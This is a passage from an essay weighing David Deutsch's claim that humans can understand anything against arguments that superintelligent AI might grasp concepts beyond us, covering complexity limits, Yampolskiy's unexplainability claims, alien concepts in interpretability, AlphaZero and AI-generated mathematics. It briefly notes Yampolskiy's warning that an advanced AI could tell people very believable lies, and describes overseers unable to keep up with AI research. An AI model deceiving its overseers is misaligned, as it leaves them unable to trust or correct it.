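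Computer scientists ask how fast the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. The growth is polynomial if the number of steps grows like *n*<sup>2</sup> or some other fixed power of the size *n*, and exponential if it grows like 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by the method children learn at school takes about *n*<sup>2</sup>, or a million, steps. At one step a second, a person working eight hours a day could finish in five weeks. Trying every string of 1,000 bits takes 2<sup>1000</sup> steps, and Aaronson notes that the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before a computer finished. The distinction between polynomial and exponential growth matches the difference between practical and impractical methods surprisingly often, though not always. An algorithm that took *n*<sup>10,000</sup> steps would be polynomial but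 useless.

This matters for discovery, especially for the clerk who writes out every possible string. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Kurt Gödel considered a similar search, asking how many steps a machine needs to find out whether a statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols. A machine could always try every string up to that length. But if the number of steps some method needed grew only like *n* or *n*<sup>2</sup>, Gödel wrote, machines could replace the mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms.

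The modern version of Gödel's question is whether P equals NP. P contains the problems that computers can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains the problems, such as sudoku, whose solutions they can check in polynomial time. If P equalled NP, finding a solution would never be much harder than recognising one. Aaronson compares this to a world in which anyone who could appreciate a great symphony could also compose one. Nobody has proved that P and NP are different, but almost everyone in the field assumes they are. If so, a mind may easily recognise a good explanation but have no efficient way to find it.

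Exponential growth in the work required limits larger minds too. Suppose a mind is a million times faster than ours, and we both search for proofs by trying every string of bits. Since 2<sup>20</sup> is about a million, it can search strings only 20 bits longer than ours in the same time. If the work grows like *n*<sup>2</sup>, where *n* is the size of the problem, it can handle problems a thousand times bigger. If it only has to read, it can get through a million times as much. So a larger mind has the greatest advantage when an explanation is long but the work of following it grows slowly, and speed alone helps it very little when the only method is blind search.

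### What tools can and can't make up for

Deutsch's premise that tools make up for a lack of speed and memory is true of computation, up to the limits just described. For example, no group of people could have settled the colouring problem by the same method without a machine.

Whether using an external aid helps a person understand something depends on what the person gets back from it. In *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter grants that Einstein and his pencil were cleverer than Einstein alone, but says this was because the important points ended up in Einstein's brain, where he could reason further with them. When a computer checks 200 terabytes and prints "true", the person gets back only that word.

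The same commenter imagines explaining to a kindergarten child how group theory bears on the physics of semiconductors. The child could learn to manipulate the symbols, so he could perform any single operation. But he wouldn't know why he was doing any of it, and if he forgot a step he couldn't work it out again. He could grow up and learn the physics. The two sides disagree about whether an adult faced with a much longer explanation is in the same position as this child.

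Another objection in the same discussion is that there can be no jump to universality "because there is no jump to infinity". On this view, only a machine with infinite memory is truly universal, and people are finite. But the same argument would rule out laptops, which we have good reason to call universal. We can ignore a laptop's memory limit because we know that if it ran out and its owner added more, the same program would carry on.

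The hard question for Deutsch is whether external memory can extend what a person can understand, as a notebook extends what she can compute. If she needs to consider all the parts of an explanation together but can't hold them all in mind, writing them down won't be enough, and she would need a different brain.

### If the remedy is a bigger brain

Deutsch allows for changes to the brain, and if a device could replace a missing part, someone could presumably also design one that enlarges working memory. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* objects that this shifts the definition. A radically enhanced person would have a different kind of intelligence, so her success would not show that human beings are universal.

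The objection has some force, because the same reasoning seems to apply to apes. If a human counts as a universal explainer because she could understand everything after an operation, then the ape whose neurons Deutsch imagines changing should count too, yet he denies that apes are explainers.

His principled answer is that the ape would need a new program, whereas the human would keep hers and gain only speed and memory. A chess program plays better on a faster computer, but it is still the same program. On this view, an enhancement is fair only if it adds speed and memory without adding new ways of thinking. But that would rule out Deutsch's own example, a device that supplies the missing piece of brain needed to form an alien concept.

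It is also unclear whether a brain's memory can be separated from its way of thinking. A computer stores its program and data in the same memory, but an engineer can add more memory without changing either. In a brain, the connections that store knowledge also carry out much of the thinking, and nobody knows how to expand working memory without changing how a person thinks. Someone who could consider forty things at once might reason in ways that never occur to us, even if the change was meant only to add capacity.

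A gradual change makes it harder to say that she is no longer human. If her brain grew by a tenth of a per cent each day, she might not notice the change from one day to the next, but after 20 years her brain would be almost 1,500 times as large. She would remember her old life, and she could reasonably say that she was the same person and had come to understand more. Like Dummett's strokes, this is a series of small steps, so there would be no particular day on which she stopped being a human being in the ordinary sense.

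We already say that a baby can in principle learn quantum theory, although her brain must grow a great deal first. Ordinary human development provides that growth, but it doesn't lead to a brain 1,500 times as large. The LessWrong commenter accepts that a future self with slowly added hardware could understand anything, but doubts that this future self could explain it to the present one. If the commenter is right, Deutsch's claim may be true of what people could become but not of people as they are now.

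## What follows for minds much larger than ours

Unlike someone whose brain grew a little every day, an AI would not have started out human, and it might one day do every kind of mental work better than people do.

Deutsch expects that an AI able to create explanations would be a person. It could think faster than we do and remember more, but it would have no kind of understanding that we lack, so given enough time we could learn whatever it had worked out. Vlerick, Boudry and Edis don't have to make a firm prediction, because they think what people can understand depends partly on aids nobody has invented yet. A very intelligent machine willing to teach might be one of those aids.

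By Fodor's argument, a larger mind would have limits too. If its limits differed from ours, we might understand some things that it never could, however good it was at everything else.

### Speed, numbers and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described several kinds of larger mind in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, quotes his definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom distinguishes three forms:

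- A speed superintelligence thinks faster than people do. At a thousand times human speed, it would do a year's thinking in under nine hours.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system. It is best at work that its members can divide among themselves.
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and also much smarter.

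Only a quality superintelligence seems to threaten Deutsch's view, but Bostrom also argues that all three forms could eventually do the same things. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of part of the book, explains that he distinguishes a mind's direct reach, the tasks it is good at itself, from its indirect reach, which also includes what it could do by first creating another kind of mind. All three forms have the same indirect reach because a fast mind could use its extra time to design a smarter one, and a smart mind could design faster hardware or make many copies of itself.

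Indirect reach is about which tasks a mind can get done, while Deutsch's universality, which sounds similar, is about what a mind can understand. If engineers build a quality superintelligence and it discovers a theory they could never understand, the theory was within their indirect reach all along.

Chimpanzees don't have this indirect reach, because they can't design another mind. Bostrom's argument therefore applies only to minds that have passed some threshold. The chimpanzee comparison raises the question of whether there is another threshold above us.

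### Does the gap repeat above us?

Bostrom illustrates quality with animals that can't match human abilities even when "intensely trained by human instructors" (quoted in Sotala). Rees uses the chimpanzee in the same way. Both comparisons suggest a series that runs from the chimpanzee to the human to something further on. Deutsch, by contrast, thinks that our ancestors crossed a threshold and that there isn't another.

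Comparing chimpanzees with humans shows that minds can differ in kind, but two cases aren't enough to show whether there is a further kind beyond ours. Suppose someone knows only about finite automata and pushdown automata. She sees that adding a stack lets a machine do something new, so she predicts that a better kind of memory would do so again. She is right, because a Turing machine's tape does. If someone who already knows about Turing machines makes the same prediction, she is wrong, as far as anyone can tell. Yet both people have the same sort of evidence, which is that the machine they are considering can do more than a weaker one.

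People sometimes object that a chimpanzee comparing itself with an ant could have argued that nothing was above chimpanzees. Deutsch can answer that no chimpanzee has ever argued anything, and that the ability to ask whether some things are beyond us is part of what our ancestors gained. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that we could ask, let alone answer, every question that has an answer.

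A different argument starts from how recently civilisation began. Human brains have hardly changed in 40,000 years, but people built cities, telescopes and computers only in the last part of that time. If much less intelligent ancestors could have built these things, they probably would have. So we may be close to the least intelligent creatures that could build a civilisation at all, as the first animals with wings were probably poor fliers. An albatross can cross an ocean, which those first fliers surely couldn't, but it still does so by flying. Similarly, the argument gives us good reason to think that minds could be far better than ours, but much weaker reason to expect a new kind of mind.

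Deutsch's threshold implies that a mind either is a universal explainer or isn't. That leaves the question of how able a person has to be to count as one, and why someone very slightly less able wouldn't. Deutsch says that every healthy person is well past the threshold. But if universality comes in degrees, a larger mind might have more of it than we do.

It is also unclear how much of the gap between apes and people lies in the brain. A fairer comparison would set one chimpanzee beside one human without a culture, who would lack most of what impresses us about humans. A person who grew up alone would never invent algebra, for example. But a chimpanzee that grows up among people doesn't learn algebra either, so there must be some difference between the two brains.

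### When a difference in degree is enough

In online debates about superintelligence, some people accept that there is no higher kind of mind than ours but think this hardly matters, because a large enough advantage in speed and memory would have the same practical effect as a difference in kind.

Suppose a company runs a hundred AI researchers, each working a thousand times as fast as a person. In one year they do 100,000 years' worth of research. A hundred people read the results full time, and each can understand in a day what would have taken a human researcher a hundred days to discover. The readers get through 10,000 years' worth of research a year, so they fall another 90,000 years' worth behind each year, even though they could understand any one of the results.

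If an official has to decide by Friday whether such a machine may run the power grid, it doesn't help her to know that she could understand its plan in a thousand years. The reply is correct in her case. But because the difference is one of degree, she still has remedies that a difference in kind would rule out. She can choose which parts of the plan to study, and someone can look for a shorter way to explain them.

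A medieval lord who saw a cannon for the first time might have had no idea what was happening, but someone could have taught him in an afternoon that gunpowder is a mixture of saltpetre, charcoal and sulphur. Lack of knowledge alone was enough to baffle him. So if an AI bewilders us, it doesn't follow that we could never understand what it is doing.

### Yampolskiy's two impossibility claims

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks that part of a superintelligence's reasoning would be permanently beyond us. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he defends two claims. The first, "unexplainability", is that an advanced AI couldn't explain some of its decisions in a way that was both completely accurate and comprehensible. The second, "incomprehensibility", is that for some decisions, no human could completely understand any completely accurate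 explanation.

Yampolskiy imagines a neural network that approves or rejects mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. If the bank gives a rejected applicant all hundred facts and the network's weights, the explanation is accurate but no use to her. If the bank gives her only the two most important facts, she can understand the explanation, but it leaves out 98 others that also contributed. He concludes that a non-trivial explanation can't be both accurate and understandable.

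His own example from chess suggests otherwise. He says a superintelligent chess program might explain why it sacrificed its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. That explanation is non-trivial and completely accurate, and a good player could follow it. The bank might similarly tell the applicant that it would have approved her mortgage if her income had been a tenth higher. This can be exactly true, and she can understand it without looking at any weights.

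Yampolskiy also relies on the fact that no method can compress every string of digits. Some decisions may therefore have no accurate explanation shorter than the whole network that made them. But he accepts that another AI would face the same problem. As with LeCun's patternless rules, if nobody can shorten the explanation, the limit isn't specific to humans.

He also thinks a human mind can't fully understand a mind with more states than it has, because it has too few states to represent all of the other mind's states. This is true if fully understanding something means having a separate mental state for each of its states, but we don't normally require that. A girl who understands multiplication can multiply any two whole numbers, even though there are more pairs of whole numbers than her brain has states.

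Yampolskiy predicts a barrier at concepts that would need an IQ above 250, because no one has ever scored that high. But IQ scores rank people against one another and don't measure how hard a concept is. On the usual scale the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, so 250 is ten standard deviations above the average. If scores follow the normal curve, only about one person in 10<sup>23</sup> would reach it, so we would expect nobody to score 250 regardless of what people can understand.

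His strongest argument is about memory. He imagines a machine that can hold a trillion items in short-term memory, compared with about seven for people. Just as a finite automaton can't recognise some strings, he argues, people will in practice fail to understand some of the machine's explanations. He says people and the machine are "simply not in the same class of automata", but accepts that in theory unlimited time would put them in the same one. This concedes much of Deutsch's position, since Deutsch allows people as much time as they like.

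Yampolskiy points out that people are also bad at explaining some of their own decisions, such as how they recognise a face. Sotala retells a story from the psychologist Gary Klein in which such a decision was explained later. A fire lieutenant and his crew were spraying water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. Something seemed wrong to him, so he ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed as soon as they had left. He couldn't say why he had given the order, and at first he credited extrasensory perception. In a later interview he recalled that the water had little effect, and that the room was much too hot and too quiet for a small kitchen fire. The main fire was in a basement he didn't know about. Similarly, an AI might be unable to explain a decision that has a short explanation, and people might find that explanation themselves.

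### What it knows, how it works and what it will do

When people say that we could understand a superintelligence, they may mean that we could understand what it knows, understand how it works, or predict what it will do. One of these claims can be true while another is false, even when one person tries to understand another. A beginner at chess can learn from a grandmaster why a certain move was good, but he would need to know a great deal of neuroscience to understand how her brain found it. And if he could predict all of her moves, he could play as well as she does by making the moves he predicted she would make.

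Deutsch's view gives the most support to the claim that we could understand what a much larger mind knows. If we are universal explainers, we can understand any true explanation it has. The mind might even teach us, although Yampolskiy warns that an advanced AI could tell us very believable lies. We could look for faults in what it told us, as we do with human teachers.

If we are universal explainers, we could also understand how a much larger mind works, since its workings presumably have an explanation. But possibly nobody has found that explanation yet, including the mind itself. People still don't know how their own minds come up with new ideas. An accurate explanation might also be extremely long, as Suzuki and Wang's theorem suggests for AIs that perform well in complex environments.

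Universality gives little support to the idea that we could predict what the mind will do. Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict a future discovery in full, because the prediction would already contain the discovery. If a superintelligence is a universal explainer, it will create explanations that no one has thought of, and some of its actions will depend on them. So in this respect, Deutsch's view implies that we *can't* predict everything it will do. (It can't predict everything that we will do either.)

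Even a good theory often doesn't allow detailed predictions. Sotala gives the example of weather forecasts, which become less reliable further into the future because small measurement errors grow. Suppose an error doubles every day. Measurements twice as accurate give forecasters one more day, but to gain ten days they need measurements about a thousand times as accurate. This problem would limit a superintelligence's predictions of the weather, as well as our predictions of a superintelligence that reacted to the weather.

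Some useful predictions need very little understanding. A chess player who can't guess any of a strong program's moves can still be confident that it will beat him. Similarly, engineers might be able to show that an AI will never send a message outside its own network without knowing what it will think about.

### Alien concepts

These limits matter in practice to researchers who study neural networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the set of concepts a machine uses, *C*<sub>M</sub>, with the set a human interpreter can understand without special help, *C*<sub>H</sub>. Some concepts may be in *C*<sub>M</sub> but not in *C*<sub>H</sub>. People can learn some of these through effort, a good translation or a good explanation, as physicists learned the concept of an isotope. Alien concepts are those in *C*<sub>M</sub> that cannot be translated into terms any human could understand.

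Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe alien concepts both as "effectively untranslatable" and as "fundamentally incomprehensible", but a concept could be untranslatable in practice without being incomprehensible. A machine's concept could have a definition in human terms that is at least a million pages long. Nobody would read it, but Deutsch could accept any number of concepts like that. But if the machine has a primitive concept that people can't acquire or build from the concepts they have, as Fodor's argument would allow, then a longer definition wouldn't help and Deutsch would be wrong.

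Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism amounts to assuming that few or none of the concepts that matter are alien. They say that they provide "no arguments" for its truth, but they argue that interpretability research depends on it. That gives researchers a reason to hope that the principle is true, but it is not evidence that it is.

The weak form of the principle, that humans can understand most of the important behaviour, might not be very reassuring. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest measuring "most" by how much of the variation in a network's behaviour an explanation accounts for. An explanation could account for 99 per cent of the variation in a medical network's recommendations and still leave out the rare cases in which the network recommends a fatal dose.

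Ayonrinde and Jaburi fear that if the principle is false, people will be "epistemically disempowered", living in a world built with knowledge that no human has. If it is true, people could learn whatever machines learn, but the official with the power grid could still be disempowered in this sense, because she may not have time to learn it.

Researchers can look for alien concepts much more directly than Rees can look for truths beyond human understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set three conditions for saying that a pattern of activity in a network represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property. The network must use this information, so that removing it makes the network perform worse. And researchers must be able to change the pattern so that the network mistakes one thing for another.

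If researchers remove a pattern from a chess network and the network starts to lose, they have good evidence that the pattern matters, even if they don't know what it stands for. They could list such patterns and track how many of them people can explain. One unexplained pattern wouldn't prove much, because someone might explain it later. But if the list kept growing and people explained hardly any of the patterns, that would be evidence against Explanatory Optimism.

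### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became far better at chess than any human by playing against itself. No human taught it strategy, so it could have developed concepts that people don't have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find some of these concepts and teach them to people. (Demis Hassabis, who argued with LeCun about general intelligence, was one of them.)

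Schut and colleagues looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that seemed to correspond to strategic ideas. They kept the ideas that appeared to be new to human chess and that they could teach to another program, and chose positions that illustrated each idea well. Four top grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in some of these positions, then studied the moves AlphaZero preferred, and finally tried new positions. All four improved. Schut and colleagues concluded that AlphaZero may have chess knowledge that people lack, but that this knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp".

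The success of these lessons is good evidence that a machine can have a concept that people lack but can learn. It also counts against the view that whatever makes a program superhuman must be beyond our understanding.

The AlphaZero study by Schut and colleagues is weaker evidence that no concept is alien, mainly because they discarded any concept that they couldn't teach to another program. If AlphaZero had a concept that nobody could learn from examples, this step would probably have removed it before any grandmaster saw it.

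Four people are also too few to rule out other reasons for the improvement. After seeing several of AlphaZero's surprising moves, a grandmaster might simply have started to look for surprising moves. A grandmaster might also find the right move without being able to say why it is right. He could then use the concept, but by Deutsch's standard he wouldn't yet have an explanation.

The experiment doesn't test Fodor's argument either. AlphaZero's ideas are about pieces, squares, threats and time, and the grandmasters already had all of these concepts. They may have learnt to combine these concepts in a new way.

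### Seven hundred manuscripts

Mathematicians had many more machine-made ideas to understand after 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, grouped into 372 families of results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions in 63 per cent of the 372 families and solutions to special cases in another 27 per cent.

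About 42 per cent of the main results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. As with the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples, people can have good reason to believe such a result without grasping why it is true. But the computer only checks that the proof establishes the statement someone typed in, which may differ from the one mathematicians care about. A person who means to write "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" might accidentally write "some even number", and the computer would accept a one-line proof that 4 is 2 + 2. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

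A case from the month before shows this is a realistic worry. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Its AI agents took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to put it into Lean and check it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean version doesn't correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does contain a solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So mathematicians who had worked through the paper had been studying an argument that the computer hadn't checked.

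OpenAI found other errors itself. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says the company withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 more. A company representative said the company had released about half of the results without full verification.

Many of the papers are very hard to read. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that he said "it would have gone straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, thinks the papers contain some outstanding ideas but are badly written, and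 that some are wrong, according to news.at's *Mathematik und KI*.

If the papers are hard to follow because they are badly written, they aren't evidence of alien concepts. Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, says the ideas are hard to find in the AI proofs she has examined. She points out that companies train these models to find answers, not to help people understand them. Her remarks appear in a Greek newspaper article, Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), which also describes two cases that turned out very differently.

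Both cases involve Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic. In July 2026, after a weekend of work with an AI, he presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when a polynomial change of coordinates is reversible. Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney says that it showed mathematicians had been approaching the problem the wrong way, and that they understood it quickly. A huge advance on Hadamard matrices followed a month later, but with no indication of how the AI had done it. These matrices are square grids of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Anyone can check such a grid by comparing its rows, but a correct grid needn't reveal the idea behind it.

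There are other signs that people can learn from these results. In May, an AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, says that the disproof had already led to further developments in both fields. OpenAI is assessing its own work here, but we would expect such developments if people can absorb the ideas in at least some machine proofs.

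CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* (2026) reports that a mathematician at Anthropic claimed a much larger result on 20 November. He said that, working with the company's model Claude, he had solved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which has important consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians haven't confirmed the solution, which is about 250,000 pages long, 25 times as long as the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Reading it at a page a day would take almost 700 years.

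The solution's length may make the argument look harder than it is. It is 17 million lines of Lean, and Lean proofs are usually much longer than ordinary ones because they spell out steps that a mathematician would skip. The solution may contain an explanation of ordinary length.

The experts who advised OpenAI on its October release called it a first step in the process of human understanding. Two months is a very short time in mathematics, so it would be unfair to count everything people don't yet understand against Deutsch. It would count against him if mathematicians spent decades on a proof, with help from AIs built to teach, and still couldn't see the idea behind it, while other AIs kept using that idea to prove new theorems. Those theorems would make it hard to say that there was nothing to understand.

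Before then, mathematics may come to resemble particle physics, in which hundreds of researchers work together to understand a result. Jon Keating of Oxford wonders whether this will happen. If it does, mathematicians might understand some proofs only as a group.

Deutsch needn't regard OpenAI's model as an explainer. People chose the 4,000 problems, whereas the test he and Sam Altman agreed on would also require a machine to explain why it had chosen its problem. A machine can be far better than we are at finding proofs without understanding anything we couldn't.
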